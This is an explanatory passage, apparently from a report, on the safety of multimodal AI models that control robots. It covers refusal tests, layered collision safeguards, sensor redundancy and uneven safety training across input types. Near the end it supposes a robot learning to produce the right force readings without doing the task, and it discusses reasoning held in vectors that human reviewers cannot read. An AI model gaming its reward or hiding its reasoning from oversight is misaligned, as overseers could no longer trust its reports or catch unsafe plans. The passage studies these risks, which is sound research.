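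Some tests put a general model in charge of a robot's movements. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six such models four unsafe instructions and recorded how often they refused. Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. This shows that refusals can carry over from conversation to robot control, at least when the harm is plain from the instruction. It provides little evidence about how models handle hazards the instruction doesn't mention, such as a kettle the robot could knock over while reaching for a cup.

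A direct test would be to give one model the same hazards both as questions and as tasks, then count how often it avoids the hazards it named correctly. If it named a hazard but didn't avoid it, the fault would lie somewhere between recognition and movement. If it failed to do either, the problem would more likely be perception or knowledge.

Robot makers don't rely on the model alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about safety before acting to separate low-level systems that prevent collisions. A collision sensor that cuts the power works even when the model has misunderstood the scene. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop work when people enter their operating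 area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Can one sense check another?

Closer integration might let a robot use one sensor to detect hazards that another misses. Suppose a camera and a microphone each miss 10% of hazards, and the robot stops if either detects one. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of hazards. But if each also gives false alarms in 5% of safe situations, the robot would stop unnecessarily in about 10% of them. A system that weighed the two signals by their reliability could do better than this simple rule.

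The calculation assumes that each input's misses are independent of the other's, and closer integration can weaken that independence. If an omni model misses an off-screen siren because it guesses the sound from the picture, its audio input in effect provides no independent check, and the combined miss rate could stay at 10%. A robot would need to connect its senses well enough to compare them, while still reporting what each one detected by itself.

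Experiments with touch support part of this idea, since touch helped robots respond to changes in contact that their cameras barely showed. The trials measured completed tasks, not injuries or hazards avoided, so the safety benefit is a reasonable inference.

There is more direct evidence that better-connected modalities can make safety judgments more consistent, because the repairs above restored many of the missing refusals. But greater consistency can also spread mistakes across modalities. A model that wrongly refuses a typed medical question would then refuse the spoken version too.

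### More inputs and physical consequences

Each new type of input gives developers more to test. Text, images, sound and video, alone or together, make 15 possible combinations, and safety training on one combination doesn't reliably protect the others. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on two existing image-and-text safety datasets. With the first, the model's compliance with harmful image requests fell from 82.1% to 34.1%, but its compliance with harmful video requests rose from 65.6% to 72.8%. With the second, image compliance fell to 63.2% and video compliance rose to 88.6%.

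More inputs don't always make a model less safe. In the same study, all three unmodified models complied less often with omni-modal requests than with image-only ones. The extra information may have made the requests clearer, or the written part may have triggered refusals that the models had learned from text.

Astra's movements damaged equipment in one team's tests, and the team stopped them. Giving a model a body leaves less time to correct its mistakes, though it doesn't by itself make the model's judgment worse. A chatbot's bad answer usually harms someone only if a person acts on it, whereas nobody may have time to intervene when a robot drops a pan of hot oil.

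### Rewards from a flawed view of the world

A system that learns from feedback gets better at whatever the feedback measures. If a robot's reward came from the kind of camera image that misled Astra about the mug and the peg, training would reinforce that mistake. A force sensor could detect that the peg wasn't carrying the mug's weight, so adding one might make the reward more accurate. But the robot might also learn to produce the right force reading without doing the task.

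Ma and Lin saw a mild version of this problem in audio-visual models, where rewards meant to make a model use the right input had the opposite effect. Their experiment involved no robot and no harmful behaviour. It is not yet known whether robots that learn for months from their own sensors would develop more serious faults, because most published trials last minutes or hours.

### Reasoning without words

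People can read a model's written reasoning and sometimes catch a mistake before the model acts. Jindal and colleagues found that reasoning more before answering helped every model they tested respect physical limits, and trained models to write out how a robot's limits apply to the objects in view. They note that a model's reasoning can also stay in its internal vectors, where no one can read it directly.

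Closer integration could move more of a model's reasoning out of words. A model that processes sound directly leaves no transcript, a unified model can plan in pictures, and a world model can predict the next touch as a vector. People can still inspect some of these forms directly. When Ovis-U1 drew pictures that broke the rules of a maze, anyone could have seen the error. But checking a predicted touch vector would take a decoder or a probe, and a probe can miss what the model uses.

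Written reasoning isn't a complete safeguard either, because the text may leave out what determined the action. Researchers could measure how much oversight depends on words by having a model solve the same tasks with written, drawn and purely internal reasoning, and counting how many unsafe plans a reviewer stops in each case. None of the multimodal reasoning experiments described above made this comparison.
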